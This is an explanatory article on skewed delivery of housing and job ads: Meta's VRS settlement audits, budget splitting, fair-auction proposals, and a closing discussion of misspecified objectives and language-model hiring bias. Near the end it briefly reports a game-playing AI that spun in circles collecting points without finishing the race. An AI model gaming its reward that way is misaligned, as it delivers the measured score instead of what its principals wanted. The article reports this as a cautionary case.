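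| Version | Fewer ads over the limit for gender | Fewer ads over the limit for race |
|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 54% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 76% | 54% |

If 40% of housing ads had been over the limit for race, for example, the better version would have left about 18% over it. Both versions had done better in simulations, where the second cut the number of ads over the limit by 92% for gender and 68% for race. The researchers attribute the difference to the demands of running VRS on a live system and imperfections in the simulator.

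### Targets and the reviewer

In January 2023, Meta and the government agreed on what proportion of housing ads had to stay within the limits. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* announced that the targets would rise in stages until the end of that year. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the government accepted, then checked Meta's results every four months. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) and two earlier reports give these proportions of ads with a variance of at most 10%:

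| Reporting period | Gender, target | Gender, result | Race, target | Race, result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First period, 2023 | 82.6% | 89.7% | 72.2% | 77.2% |
| January–April 2024 | 91.7% | 95.5% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| May–August 2024 | 91.7% | 95.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |

Meta also had to keep 84.5% of ads within a stricter 5% limit for gender, and 61.0% for race. In the last of these periods, it achieved 89.0% and 68.8%. A second set of targets covered all ads with at least 300 impressions. Meta met those too, though in early 2024 it beat the race target under the 10% limit by only 1.3 points.

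Meta complied, but in mid-2024 about one in seven of the larger housing ads still had a variance above 10% for race, and nearly a third were above 5%.

Guidehouse could check Meta's variance calculations but not the impression counts behind them. For each ad, Meta gave Guidehouse the total impressions that each group in the eligible audience had received, each group's impressions of that ad, and the variance Meta had calculated. Guidehouse repeated the calculation and found a difference of 0.0% between its results and Meta's.

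The settlement required Meta to provide any information needed to verify compliance, but Guidehouse wrote that data on individual impressions was "not available". Guidehouse instead tested Meta's sampling, privacy noise and estimates of race on a dataset it had invented. Imana and colleagues add that Guidehouse ran no test ads, received no information about costs and was paid by Meta.

The reviews still uncovered some problems. In June 2024, Guidehouse reported that Meta had left out some housing ads that advertisers had also labelled as job or credit ads. During follow-up questions about the invented data, Meta discovered that its software sometimes sampled too few people when estimating the eligible audience. It introduced a fix on 16 January 2024. Guidehouse calculated that neither problem could have changed the verdict.

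### Running the same ad with and without VRS

Imana and colleagues were the first to test VRS independently on real ads. Advertisers can't switch VRS on or off, but they must label housing ads, and the label triggers VRS. The researchers therefore ran each ad twice, once labelled as housing and once unlabelled.

Leaving the label off a real housing ad would have broken Meta's rules, so the researchers advertised other things. They expected an ad for a hair product to skew towards Black women and one for golf to skew towards white men. The other four ads were for two colleges, insurance and a financial product. They tested each ad for gender and for race on three audiences, making 36 pairs. Each ad had $20 to spend over 24 hours and received about 1,500 impressions on average.

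In all 18 race comparisons, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. In 15 of them, VRS brought it below 5%. The gender comparisons are less informative because the variance was already below 5% without VRS for 15 of the 18 ads.

Errors in Meta's estimates of race could hide a real gap in its own figures. The researchers avoided this problem by using the race recorded in North Carolina's voter register, and they still found that VRS had a large effect.

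Its effect was much weaker when they labelled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad:

| Label on the hair-product ad | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The researchers estimated that Black people made up 42% of the eligible audience, so the job and credit versions were still at least 13 percentage points away from that share. This result comes from a single ad run on three audiences, and it would be useful to repeat the test with an ad for a real job. But the result fits Meta's incentives, because the settlement set targets only for housing ads and Meta has published none for job or credit ads. Although much of the research on skewed delivery concerns job ads, these ads seem to get a weaker correction than housing ads.

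VRS also reduced reach and raised costs. Ads with the housing label reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person cost 12.0% more to reach. These are largely the same finding, because the budgets were fixed. If $20 reaches 1,000 people without VRS and 902 with it, the cost per person rises from 2.0 to 2.2 cents. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw it less, an outcome known as levelling down.

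This is expected from how VRS works. Without VRS, an optimizer that buys the cheapest results shows the ad to the people who are cheapest to reach. VRS bids less for some of them and more for people who cost more to reach, so the same budget buys fewer impressions. Meta could have absorbed the difference, but the researchers paid for it out of their ad budgets.

### How far to trust the test

The main weakness is the baseline. Outsiders can't observe the eligible ratio, so Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that ran with VRS. Those ratios were bound to be close to their own average. If VRS had moved every ad towards the wrong mix of people, it would still have looked like a success by this method.

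Two findings suggest the baseline is roughly right. VRS brought very different ads to similar racial shares, which would be unlikely if it weren't adjusting them toward a common target. The average of those shares is also close to the racial make-up of the matched accounts, which doesn't depend on VRS.

The researchers also targeted the two versions of each ad at different audiences so that the versions wouldn't bid against each other, which means they may have faced different rivals. These chance differences could easily affect one pair but should mostly average out over 36 pairs. They are a bigger problem for the cost estimate than for the race result, because the race result was the same in all 18 comparisons.

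To save money, the team skipped the flipped audiences it had used in the education audit, so a regional preference for golf could have looked like a racial one.

The cost estimate is less certain for real housing ads. The tests used hair-product and golf ads because they were likely to be skewed, and an ad that needs less correction should cost less to correct. Each test also lasted only a day, and VRS took a few hours to have an effect. In Meta's own experiment, the number of ads over the limit took about two weeks to settle. The extra cost could be higher or lower for a campaign that runs for a month.

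### How an ad can meet the target and still be skewed

The settlement counts impressions rather than people. Suppose an ad's eligible audience is half men and half women. If the ad is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, its variance is zero. Upturn (2025), a US research and advocacy group, uses this example to argue that VRS needn't give more people access to an opportunity. In practice, no platform would want to show anyone a housing ad 100 times, but showing it again to a woman who is cheap to reach may well cost less than reaching another woman, and both impressions count equally towards the target.

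Imana and colleagues also point out that an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million, so Meta could meet its targets while leaving the largest ads uncorrected. To estimate the possible effect, they looked at nearly 33,000 political ads from 2024, which had 1.3 billion impressions in total. The 10% target for race allows 19% of ads to miss the limit. If the largest ads were the ones that missed, 78.9% of impressions would escape correction, compared with about 19% if the ads were chosen at random. At the 5% limit, 39% of ads can miss, and the largest 39% would account for 90.3% of impressions.

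There is no evidence that Meta does this. The Justice Department said that VRS would operate on all housing ads, and the compliance figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions are slightly better than those for all ads with at least 300. But that comparison doesn't show how well the very largest ads comply. Imana and colleagues recommend separate targets for small and large advertisers, which would close the gap.

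The 10% limit is also loose for small groups. Suppose Black people have an eligible ratio of 20% but receive only 10% of an ad's impressions, and the difference goes to white people. The variance is exactly 10%, so the ad passes, even though Black people receive half of their expected share. They are shown the ad at 44% of everyone else's rate, far below the four-fifths rule of thumb for hiring. A group with an eligible ratio of 8% could receive no impressions at all and the ad would still pass. Both ads would exceed the stricter 5% limit, but nearly four in ten of the larger ads are allowed to exceed that limit for race.

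VRS also uses the advertiser's targeting as its standard. Timmaraju and colleagues defend this by saying that Meta already restricts targeting for these ads and that the advertiser's choices keep the ads relevant. But the 2025 test ran ads with the housing label using uploaded lists of people, so advertisers can still choose individuals. If an advertiser uploads a list that is 80% male, the eligible audience will be mostly male, and VRS will steer delivery toward that same mix.

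The targets cover only sex and race, although Meta said in 2022, according to ProPublica, that its new system would also match the age of a housing ad's audience. Leaving out age makes sense for housing, since the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover it. The omission is more serious for job ads, because older applicants can miss out on those too.

### After the court's oversight

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, but the public record stops well before then. The Department of Justice's page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. The department last changed the page on 21 January 2025. Prosecutors in New York last updated their separate page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement*, on 24 January 2025. Both dates fall in the first week of President Trump's second term.

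On the four-month schedule, Guidehouse should have written about five more reports before the oversight ended, but it is unclear whether it did. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the court record in *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, shows no entries after January 2023. Guidehouse's earlier reports never appeared in that record either, so the gap is little evidence that it stopped writing them.

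It is also unclear whether Meta still uses VRS. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a manual page for advertisers updated in May 2026, still prohibits targeting housing, job and financial ads by gender, by zip code or through Lookalike Audiences. Since January 2025, the rules for US credit ads have covered financial products more broadly. But the page is about what advertisers may choose and doesn't mention VRS. Meta could keep all these restrictions and still turn VRS off, which would leave US housing ads with roughly the protection they had after 2019.

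An outsider could check whether VRS is still running by repeating the 2025 test. Three pairs of hair-product ads would cost $120 at $20 an ad, and the tester would also have to build the audiences. If the audience was again about 43% Black for the ads with the housing label and over 60% Black for those without it, VRS is almost certainly still running. If both audiences were over 60% Black, Meta has probably turned it off or weakened it.

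## Other corrections and who pays for them

Under VRS, advertisers reached a more balanced audience but fewer people for the same budget. Imana and colleagues argue that Meta's design caused this loss of reach, because a simpler correction reached more people for the same money. Other researchers have proposed changing the auction or switching off its predictions. These corrections differ in who bears the cost, and employers and landlords in the United States can't use some of them.

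### Splitting the budget

Budget splitting replaces one campaign with several, each with its own share of the money and aimed at one group. The optimizer can still choose the people who are cheapest to reach within a group, but it can't move money from one group to another.

Imana and colleagues divided $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign that targeted all four groups under VRS. They ran this comparison 36 times, using the six ads from their other tests. In the vast majority, the split campaigns reached more people in every group, so each person cost less to reach.

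The researchers don't give an average gain. They discuss reach and cost, but not how close the split audiences came to the mix that VRS aims for. The test therefore shows that VRS isn't the cheapest way to spread money across groups, but it doesn't show that splitting balances an audience equally well. Splitting also relied on better information, because the researchers took each person's race and gender from the voter register, while VRS has to infer from behaviour whose bids to raise.

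Without such a list, splitting can fail completely. Gelauff, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Advertising for Demographically Fair Outcomes*, tried to recruit a representative group of residents to vote on local projects in Durham, North Carolina, where 37% of the population was African American. When they targeted people whom Facebook had identified as interested in African American culture, only 21% of the voters they recruited were African American. With a list from the voter register, the figure was 69%. No division of the budget can reach a group's share of the population if every available campaign falls short of it, so spending everything on Facebook's category would still have produced only 21%.

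The number of campaigns also multiplies quickly. Covering two genders and four racial groups takes eight campaigns. Adding six age bands makes 48, which leaves 42 cents for each from a $20 budget. Gelauff and colleagues recommend fewer campaigns with larger audiences, for both cost and privacy reasons.

### A state agency's ads on Google

Corpus and Koenecke tested splitting in a real campaign. The state agency in their study used Google Search ads to promote a website with advice and grants for small business owners, and wanted men and women to see the ads equally. For 31 weeks from April to November 2024, it ran two campaigns that differed only in what it asked Google to maximize. Men received 55.0% of the impressions in the campaign for clicks and 48.6% in the campaign for conversions, where a conversion meant a second click on a useful link within the website.

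Men clicked on the ads at a higher rate, while women were slightly more likely to convert. These differences fit the direction of both results, but Corpus and Koenecke couldn't isolate the cause.

Google labels people as male, female or unknown, and these percentages leave out the unknown group. An advertiser that runs one campaign for men and another for women excludes everyone in that group, who may be more likely to be poor or non-binary. Google doesn't let advertisers target unknown people separately, but does let them add this group to either men or women. For six weeks in early 2025, the researchers therefore alternated between two pairs of campaigns:

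- one for women only, and one for men and unknown people
- one for men only, and one for women and unknown people

They gave the campaigns for men and for women equal budgets. Alternating the pairs kept the agency's campaigns from bidding against each other for the same people.

| Who each campaign targeted | Men's share, maximizing clicks | Men's share, maximizing conversions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (original) | 55.0% | 48.6% |
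| One gender plus unknown | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| One gender only | 52.2% | 52.6% |

Including people of unknown gender left the clicks campaign almost unchanged. The 99% interval around 54.7% runs from 53.3% to 56.1%, so the drop from 55.0% could easily be due to chance. At the original campaign's scale, that drop would mean about 400 more women, while targeting only known genders would have added more than 4,000.

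In the conversions campaign, the version that included people of unknown gender came closest to an even split. But the original was only 1.4 points away, and targeting only people of known gender skewed the split the other way. Corpus and Koenecke call including people of unknown gender a useful middle ground between skew and cost, though the evidence that it reduces skew in who sees the ads is weak.

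### Why equal money didn't buy equal delivery

One reason is price. In the clicks campaigns that targeted one gender only, men accounted for 49.9% of the spending but 52.2% of the impressions, which implies that showing an ad to a woman cost about 10% more than showing it to a man. An even split of impressions would therefore have required spending about 52% of the money on women.

The price difference changed with the targeting, which makes it harder to correct for. In the original clicks campaign, men accounted for 56.3% of the spending and 55.0% of the impressions, so their impressions cost about 5% more than women's. Google charges by the click, and men clicked more often, which may explain the difference. An agency that set its new budgets using the old prices would have moved money in the wrong direction. Corpus and Koenecke recommend adjusting the budget split repeatedly as new results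 come in.

People of unknown gender were also a problem, because the agency couldn't control how much of each budget went to them. If each campaign has $10, and Google spends $4 of the men's budget and $5 of the women's on people of unknown gender, that leaves $6 for men and $5 for women. In the real clicks campaigns that included people of unknown gender, 53.2% of the spending on people of known gender went to men, even though the budgets were equal.

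A cap on bids can increase the skew. Google gives nonprofits free advertising but limits their bids to $2 a click. In the first worked auction, the employer needed to bid about $1.67 to win a man's slot and $2.50 to win a woman's, so a $2 limit would have made the audience entirely male.

Splitting also raised the agency's cost per thousand impressions, most of all when the split campaigns excluded unknown people. A campaign with a narrower audience has fewer cheap opportunities to show an ad, and the ad platform needs time to optimize a new one. The original and split campaigns also ran at different times of year, so seasonal prices may explain part of the increase.

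This doesn't contradict the result on Meta, because Imana and colleagues compared splitting with VRS, while Corpus and Koenecke compared it with no correction. Suppose reaching 1,000 people costs $20 without a correction, $22.40 under VRS (the 12% increase from the earlier test) and $21 with splitting. Splitting is then cheaper than VRS but more expensive than no correction. The real order could still differ between Meta and Google, since neither study reports all three options.

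### Changing the auction

A platform could also build the correction into the auction. In *Toward controlling discrimination in online ad auctions*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi set limits on each group's share of an ad's impressions:

lower limit ≤ the ad's impressions in the group ÷ all the ad's impressions ≤ upper limit

They then look for the auction that earns the platform the most within those limits. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the best auction adds a fixed amount to an ad's score, or subtracts one, depending on the viewer's group. The ad with the highest adjusted score wins. (The scores are bids that the platform has already converted into expected revenue, a standard step in auction theory.)

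The job ad discussed earlier won 70% of its auctions for men and 50% of those for women, against a rival whose value was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.10. If the platform subtracts 0.01 from the ad's value for men and adds 0.01 to its value for women, the ad wins 60% of both. It gets as many impressions as before, split evenly between men and women.

The correction changes the winner only when the two ads were within 0.01 of each other, so the total value of the ads shown falls by only about 0.7%. The loss would be larger if the original gap were wider.

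Celis and colleagues tested their method on bids for search keywords that Yahoo collected in 2002 and 2003. The data didn't identify viewers' groups, so they used pairs of keywords to represent two groups and selected 3,282 pairs with unbalanced results. Even when they required each advertiser to win both keywords equally often, the platform lost less than 5% of its revenue. Each advertiser's overall share of the slots also changed little.

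This is encouraging but far from a test on a modern platform. The method assumes that the platform knows each viewer's group and how likely each advertiser is to make a given bid, that bids are independent, and that every ad already has some chance of winning with every group. The model doesn't account for real campaigns starting and stopping at different times. An advertiser could also still design an ad that appeals to only one group.

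Advertisers might also change their spending in response to new rules. *Is Fair Advertising Good for Platforms?*, by Yuan, Aseri and Mukhopadhyay, models this response. According to INFORMS's *New Research Finds That an ‘Equal Treatment’ Approach to Economic Opportunity Advertising* (2026), the paper found that an equal-treatment policy can backfire, while policies aimed at equal exposure may increase both fairness and the platform's revenue. If that holds in practice, platforms may have less reason to resist a correction than the Yahoo results suggest. But the result is theoretical, and no platform seems to have tested it.

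A different approach ignores groups. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) proposes that two viewers who attract similar bids from every advertiser should have similar chances of seeing each ad. An ordinary auction violates this rule because a tiny difference in bids can change the winner. If the platform instead chose the winner by lottery, with chances in proportion to value, the all-male audience in the first worked auction would become 54% male. This reduces the skew but doesn't remove it, and nobody needs to know a viewer's gender.

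### When equality leaves everyone worse off

Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) points out that the 2022 settlement allows a platform to equalize delivery by levelling down, which means showing an ad to fewer people in the overserved group instead of more people in the underserved group. In *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024) used simulations to study when a platform would prefer to level down.

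In Baumann and colleagues' model, the platform shows a job ad if the payment for a click, multiplied by the chance of a click, is more than it would earn by showing something else. If a click pays 20 cents and the platform can earn 3 cents by showing a man something else, it will show the job ad only to men who are at least 15% likely to click. With the click probabilities they use, about 90 men in 1,000 are that likely to click.

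Women are just as likely to click, but other advertisers pay more to reach them. The table gives the number of men and women who see the job ad, out of 1,000 of each, for two values of the alternative ad:

| Value of showing a woman something else | No correction | Equal numbers required | Equal numbers, same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 90 men, 34 women | 55 men, 55 women | 62 men, 62 women |
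| 40 cents | 90 men, no women | nobody | 45 men, 45 women |

In the first row, requiring equal numbers helps women but reduces the total from 124 to 110. In the second row, even a guaranteed click from a woman would earn the platform only half as much as the alternative, so the cheapest way to treat men and women equally is to stop showing the job ad. Men then lose 90 chances to see it without women gaining any.

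Baumann and colleagues prevent this by also requiring the platform to keep total impressions the same. In the second row, 45 women would then see the ad in place of 45 men. The platform would lose about 3.0% of its earnings from these slots, compared with 1.3% if it dropped the ad, so it has a financial reason to level down unless a rule prevents it.

Such a rule would be harder to apply, because someone would have to estimate how many impressions an ad would have received without the correction. The platform could estimate this by leaving the correction off for a small random sample of viewers. Baumann and colleagues warn that the platform could pass its losses on to advertisers, so the rule would also have to cover prices.

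The cost also depends on how equality is defined. In another simulation, women clicked on 0.5% of ads on average and men on 4.8%. Showing the ad to equal proportions of men and women cost the platform 4% of its earnings. Requiring only that the men and women who saw the ad click at the same rate cost about 0.01%. But the cheaper standard still allows an ad to go mostly to men. It also relies on accurate predictions of who will click, which the model assumes, so it would do little for a woman whom the platform wrongly expects to ignore a job ad.

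### Turning off relevance prediction

Imana and colleagues suggest letting viewers turn off relevance optimization for job, housing and credit ads while keeping it for other ads, but they haven't tested this. In the auction with predicted click rates of 3% for men and 2% for women, the platform could use 2.5% for everyone. The job ad would then be worth 0.06 whoever saw it, and its audience would be evenly split when it competed against the rival ad worth anything from 0 to 0.10.

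However, this doesn't help when the skew comes from rivals' bids. If the rival's value ranges up to 0.14 for women, as in the earlier example of market effects, the audience is still 58% male. The advertiser would also get fewer clicks for its money, because the optimizer could no longer target people likely to respond.

A setting that each viewer has to find would probably help few people. A woman who never sees ads for lumber jobs has little reason to suspect that a setting is hiding them. Turning off the predictions for everyone would avoid this problem but would also take useful matches away from people who like them.

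### Comparing the options

| Correction | Who must know viewers' groups | Who pays | Who gains | Can US advertisers use it for jobs, housing or credit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRS | Platform, to measure group totals | Advertiser, and viewers who lose access | Underserved group, unless the platform levels down | Automatic on Meta, if still running |
| Budget splitting by the advertiser | Advertiser or platform | Advertiser | Underserved group | No, platforms prohibit the targeting |
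| Budget splitting by the platform | Platform | Advertiser, unless the platform absorbs the cost | Underserved group, and possibly everyone compared with VRS | Not available, and legally uncertain |
| Limits inside the auction | Platform, for every viewer | Platform, and possibly rival advertisers | Underserved group | Not available, and legally uncertain |
| Equal delivery with a fixed total | Platform | Platform, and viewers who lose their place | Underserved group | Not available, and legally uncertain |
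| No relevance prediction | Nobody | Advertiser, through fewer clicks | People the platform expected not to respond | Not available, though a reach objective comes close |

The state agency could split its budget by gender because it was advertising public services. Corpus and Koenecke note that an employer couldn't do the same, because the platforms ban demographic targeting. The ban stops an employer from excluding women, but it also stops the employer from reserving half its budget for them. An employer could try to get around the ban by uploading separate lists of men and women, but the platform would have trouble distinguishing this from the exclusion it prohibits. The employer might also have to defend the practice in court, since each campaign would select people by sex.

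Imana and colleagues point out that Meta could split budgets for advertisers. They expect the engineering to be manageable because Meta already estimates viewers' race for VRS and offers tools that divide an advertiser's budget automatically. The legal risk may be a bigger obstacle. VRS changes bids without using an individual viewer's race, but to split budgets by race, a platform would have to assign each person to a racial group and use that label to decide which campaign could reach them. That looks more like disparate treatment, even if the purpose is to give every group a fair chance of seeing the ad.

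## What the cases show about objectives nobody chose

VRS, budget splitting and limits inside the auction all have to add a rule about who should see an ad because the optimizer's original task doesn't include one. The skew in job and housing ads therefore supports the broader claim that an optimizer can produce a stable, patterned result that none of its principals' instructions call for.

"Stable" means that the result recurs when someone repeats the test on new people, as it did in all nine comparisons of matched job ads on Facebook. "Patterned" means that the result divides along a recognizable line, such as gender or race. The result doesn't have to contradict an instruction. The state agency wanted an even split of men and women and didn't get one, but the order for the lumber ads didn't specify a mix.

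### The optimizer's problem, written out

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Google researchers, set out the problem that bidding software solves for one advertiser. In a simple version, the software has *m* chances to show the ad and has to decide which to buy:

maximize v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₘxₘ

subject to p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₘxₘ ≤ B

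Here v is the predicted value of a chance, such as the probability of a click, and p is the price of winning it. Each x is 1 if the software buys that chance and 0 if it doesn't, and B is the budget.

The solution is to buy the chances with the most predicted value per dollar until the money runs out. The software can do this by bidding v ÷ α each time, where α is the minimum value per dollar. The right α isn't known in advance, so the software adjusts it as it goes. If it is spending too fast, it raises α, which lowers every bid.

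This problem does not include gender or race. If someone swapped the gender labels of all the viewers but left the predicted values and prices alone, the software would buy exactly the same impressions, and a 90% male audience would become 90% female. Women's share of the audience is a by-product, and it matches their share of the available chances only if the chances to reach women and men meet the threshold α equally often. A difference in price, or anything that correlates with both gender and predicted value, can make the two shares differ.

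The software can skew an audience heavily for a very small gain in clicks. Suppose the earlier $100 budget again buys 2,000 impressions, the predicted click rate is 3.0% for men and 2.9% for women, and enough men are online to see all of the ads. An all-male audience should bring 60 clicks and an evenly split one 59, so the software picks the all-male audience. Most employers would presumably give up one click in sixty to avoid that, but the software's objective doesn't include this preference.

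Engineers can add such a term. In *PlatformBid*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) start from the same kind of problem and add limits that protect the platform's interests, such as a requirement that total revenue not fall below what an earlier bidding method earned. Several of them work for Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. A minimum share of women in the audience could take the same mathematical form, so the standard problem leaves out the audience's make-up because nobody added it.

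### Clicks as a stand-in

An algorithm may pursue an objective nobody chose because advertisers ask for clicks, which are easy to count, when they want something else. AI researchers call this a misspecified objective. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to spin in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

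Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that social media software trained on people's behaviour learns to provoke quick reactions because these are easier to predict than considered judgements. Lerman stresses that such systems "perform as designed" and that the fault lies in what they maximize.

A click on a job ad is also a quick reaction, and it can mislead an employer. Suppose 3% of men and 2% of women click, as in the earlier auction, but one in ten men who click is a qualified applicant, compared with one in five women. These are the results of 2,000 impressions:

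| Audience | Clicks | Qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 60 | 6 |
| Half men, half women | 50 | 7 |
| All women | 40 | 8 |

An optimizer that maximizes clicks delivers the first row, the worst one for the employer, while one that maximized qualified applicants would deliver the last. Even a perfect proxy for what the employer wants from applicants would still leave the audience's makeup to chance correlations.

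The evidence suggests this explanation is partly right. The state agency's audience came closer to an even split when it had Google optimize for conversions instead of clicks. On Facebook, though, much of the skew in job ads remained under a reach objective, which doesn't optimize for clicks.

Lerman also blames feedback, in which early popularity brings more attention and so more popularity. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman cites, people chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. Which songs became popular varied widely between identical runs. The job ads, however, skewed the same way in all nine runs. If the first few clicks in each campaign had caused the skew, some runs should have skewed the other way. Most of the pattern must have come from what Facebook's models had learned before the ads started, although years of feedback may have shaped what they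 learned.

### A gap that a person would fill

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer a second explanation. They argue that instructions to AI systems are incomplete in the same way as contracts, which economists and lawyers have long known can't cover everything. Suppose you pay someone to carry boxes across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but the worker walks around it because law and custom add an unwritten term. A worker who ignored that term might have to pay for the vase, lose future work or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over.

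They count bias in machine learning among these problems, and the comparison fits job ads well. If an employer asked a recruiter to get as many replies as possible to a driving vacancy, a conscientious recruiter wouldn't tell only men about it, even if men replied more often, because the recruiter would know the law and could guess how the employer would feel if the practice became public. The optimizer receives a budget and an objective, without any of this background knowledge.

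Ad orders have gaps for the usual reasons that contracts do. An employer may never think about the makeup of the audience, cannot specify or fully check it, and may expect a court to settle the matter later.

Drawing on economics, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that it can be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward them for test scores, because the reward draws effort away from whatever the tests don't measure. An advertiser that asks for reach instead of clicks does something similar, since it stops rewarding the easily measured result.

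The weakness of this explanation is that people don't always fill gaps fairly. At the Danish job portal Jobindex, recruiters working without the recommender still favoured men. Shared norms are also vague about numbers. They rule out telling only men about a vacancy but don't determine which of five baselines an audience should match. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that norms depend on context, since nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment.

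The 2022 settlement imposed a rule about ad audiences that Meta had not set for itself. VRS met the rule's targets but reached fewer people for the same money. The rule did not specify how many people should see an ad.

### Fair parts, unfair whole

Both explanations so far attribute the skew to a fault in one advertiser's order. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows that a skew can arise even if every order is fair, meaning that people similarly suited to an ad have similar chances of seeing it.

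Suppose Ana and Ben are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids on each of them 80% of the time. A shop selling household goods bids on Ana 60% of the time and on Ben 20%, because Ana is more likely to buy. Both advertisers are fair by this definition. If the shop wins whenever both bid, the chances of seeing the job ad are:

- for Ana, (1 − 0.6) × 0.8 = 32%
- for Ben, (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 64%

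Ben is twice as likely to see the job ad, although the employer treated them identically and the shop wasn't considering jobs. Dwork and Ilvento prove that, except in trivial cases, any two kinds of ad can have bidding rules that are fair separately but unfair together, however the platform chooses between the ads. The theorem doesn't show that real advertisers use such rules, though the researchers point to the study of science-career ads as an example.

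They also offer a remedy, in which the platform picks one advertiser at random and lets only that one decide whether to show its ad. If the platform picks each advertiser half the time, Ana and Ben both have a 40% chance of seeing the job ad. But the slot stays empty 30% of the time for Ana and 50% for Ben, up from 8% and 16%, so a platform has a reason to refuse.

Correcting the total for women can hide the problem. In another of their examples, shops bid very high to advertise to new mothers. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, 40 of whom are new mothers, and a job ad reaches 50 men, 30 of the other women and no new mothers. The employer notices the gap and bids more for women, and the ad then reaches 50 of the other women. It would now pass an audit that checked only gender, even though it still reaches no new mothers.

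Competition can't explain the whole of the skew on Facebook, because the matched job ads faced the same rivals. The three explanations also suggest different remedies, which gives a rough way to compare them:

| Explanation | Remedy it suggests | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks are a poor stand-in | Stop asking for clicks | Skew in job ads shrank but mostly persisted |
| The instructions have a gap | Add a rule about the audience | VRS sharply reduced racial skew |
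| Fair parts combine unfairly | Stop the highest value from always winning | Researchers have tried it only on old bidding data |

The gap in the instructions seems to be the most general explanation, since a rule about the audience would catch a skew from any source. It is also the least informative, because people can describe almost any unwanted result as a missing instruction after the fact.

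### Did nobody really choose it?

The optimizer did serve one principal, the platform, which wanted revenue and got it. But a wish for revenue doesn't single out men or white people. If the predicted values had been reversed, the same software would have earned the same money from the opposite audience. The pattern may also be worth little to the platform, since balancing the audiences cost it little revenue in the simulation by Celis and colleagues.

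The objection gets stronger with time, though. Before 2019, Facebook could plausibly have said it didn't know about the skew. Once researchers published their results, leaving the skew in place was a decision. "Nobody chose it" therefore describes how the skew arose much better than it explains why the skew continued.

Another objection is that advertisers did ask for clicks, and that the platform's documentation warned them this would affect who saw their ads. That makes them partly responsible for the extra skew, but nothing in the warning indicated that the selection would follow gender or race. Asking for clicks isn't asking for that skew, even if a careful advertiser might have foreseen it. The objection also doesn't apply to the reach ads, or to the audience that Facebook chose for white squares.

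The third objection is that skew may simply be efficient matching, which seems right for some ads. *Discrimination through optimization* grants that its country-music ad, which went mostly to white people, could be an example of relevance "working as intended". If white people are more interested in hearing about country albums, little has gone wrong.

For jobs, the argument depends on the auction's extreme results being worth a lot, and they may not be. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* tests a softer rule. It starts by giving every ad a 100% chance of being shown, then lowers those chances, mostly for the low-value ads, until they add up to 100%. Suppose one ad is worth $1 and a hundred others are worth 10 cents each. A lottery weighted by value would show the $1 ad only 9% of the time and keep 18% of the value that the ordinary auction achieves.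 The softer rule shows it 90% of the time and keeps 91%. On old search bids from Yahoo, the softer rule kept over 90% of the value across a wide range of settings, and up to 98%.

Those bids are weak evidence about a modern feed, so the true cost could be higher. But "value" here means value to advertisers, so the total omits the loss to a woman who would have taken a job she never heard about. Neither side can call the result efficient without counting that loss.

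### Language models that choose between candidates

Language models now score job applicants, and some of their preferences also seem to be ones that nobody requested. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, who cite the science-careers study as background, tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations. Ten pairs of models differed only in post-training, the stage at which developers adapt a model to human norms and preferences. Their figures for those pairs work out to roughly these differences in how often the model selected otherwise identical candidates:

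| Comparison | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 2.6% more often | 13.5% more often |
| Black candidates, compared with white | 1.9% more often | 10.0% more often |
| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | 3.4% less often | 8.4% less often |

A developer would be unlikely to ask for this combination. Wang and colleagues trace it partly to the public training data of Olmo 3, a family of models. In the safety training data, examples advocating equality for a group covered disability 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. This gap is a plausible cause, but the evidence is a correlation in one family of models.

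The amplification is also less dramatic than it looks, because before post-training the models barely responded to anything about a candidate, including qualifications. Afterwards, the weight on qualifications was about 3.4 to 4.5 times as large and the disability penalty was 2.5 times as large, so disability mattered less relative to qualifications. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew about fivefold, which was more than the weight on qualifications grew.

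These results change the explanation that discrimination comes from incomplete instructions. An ad optimizer can't use human norms. A language model has learned many of them from text and can use them to fill gaps in its instructions, but it may apply them unevenly.

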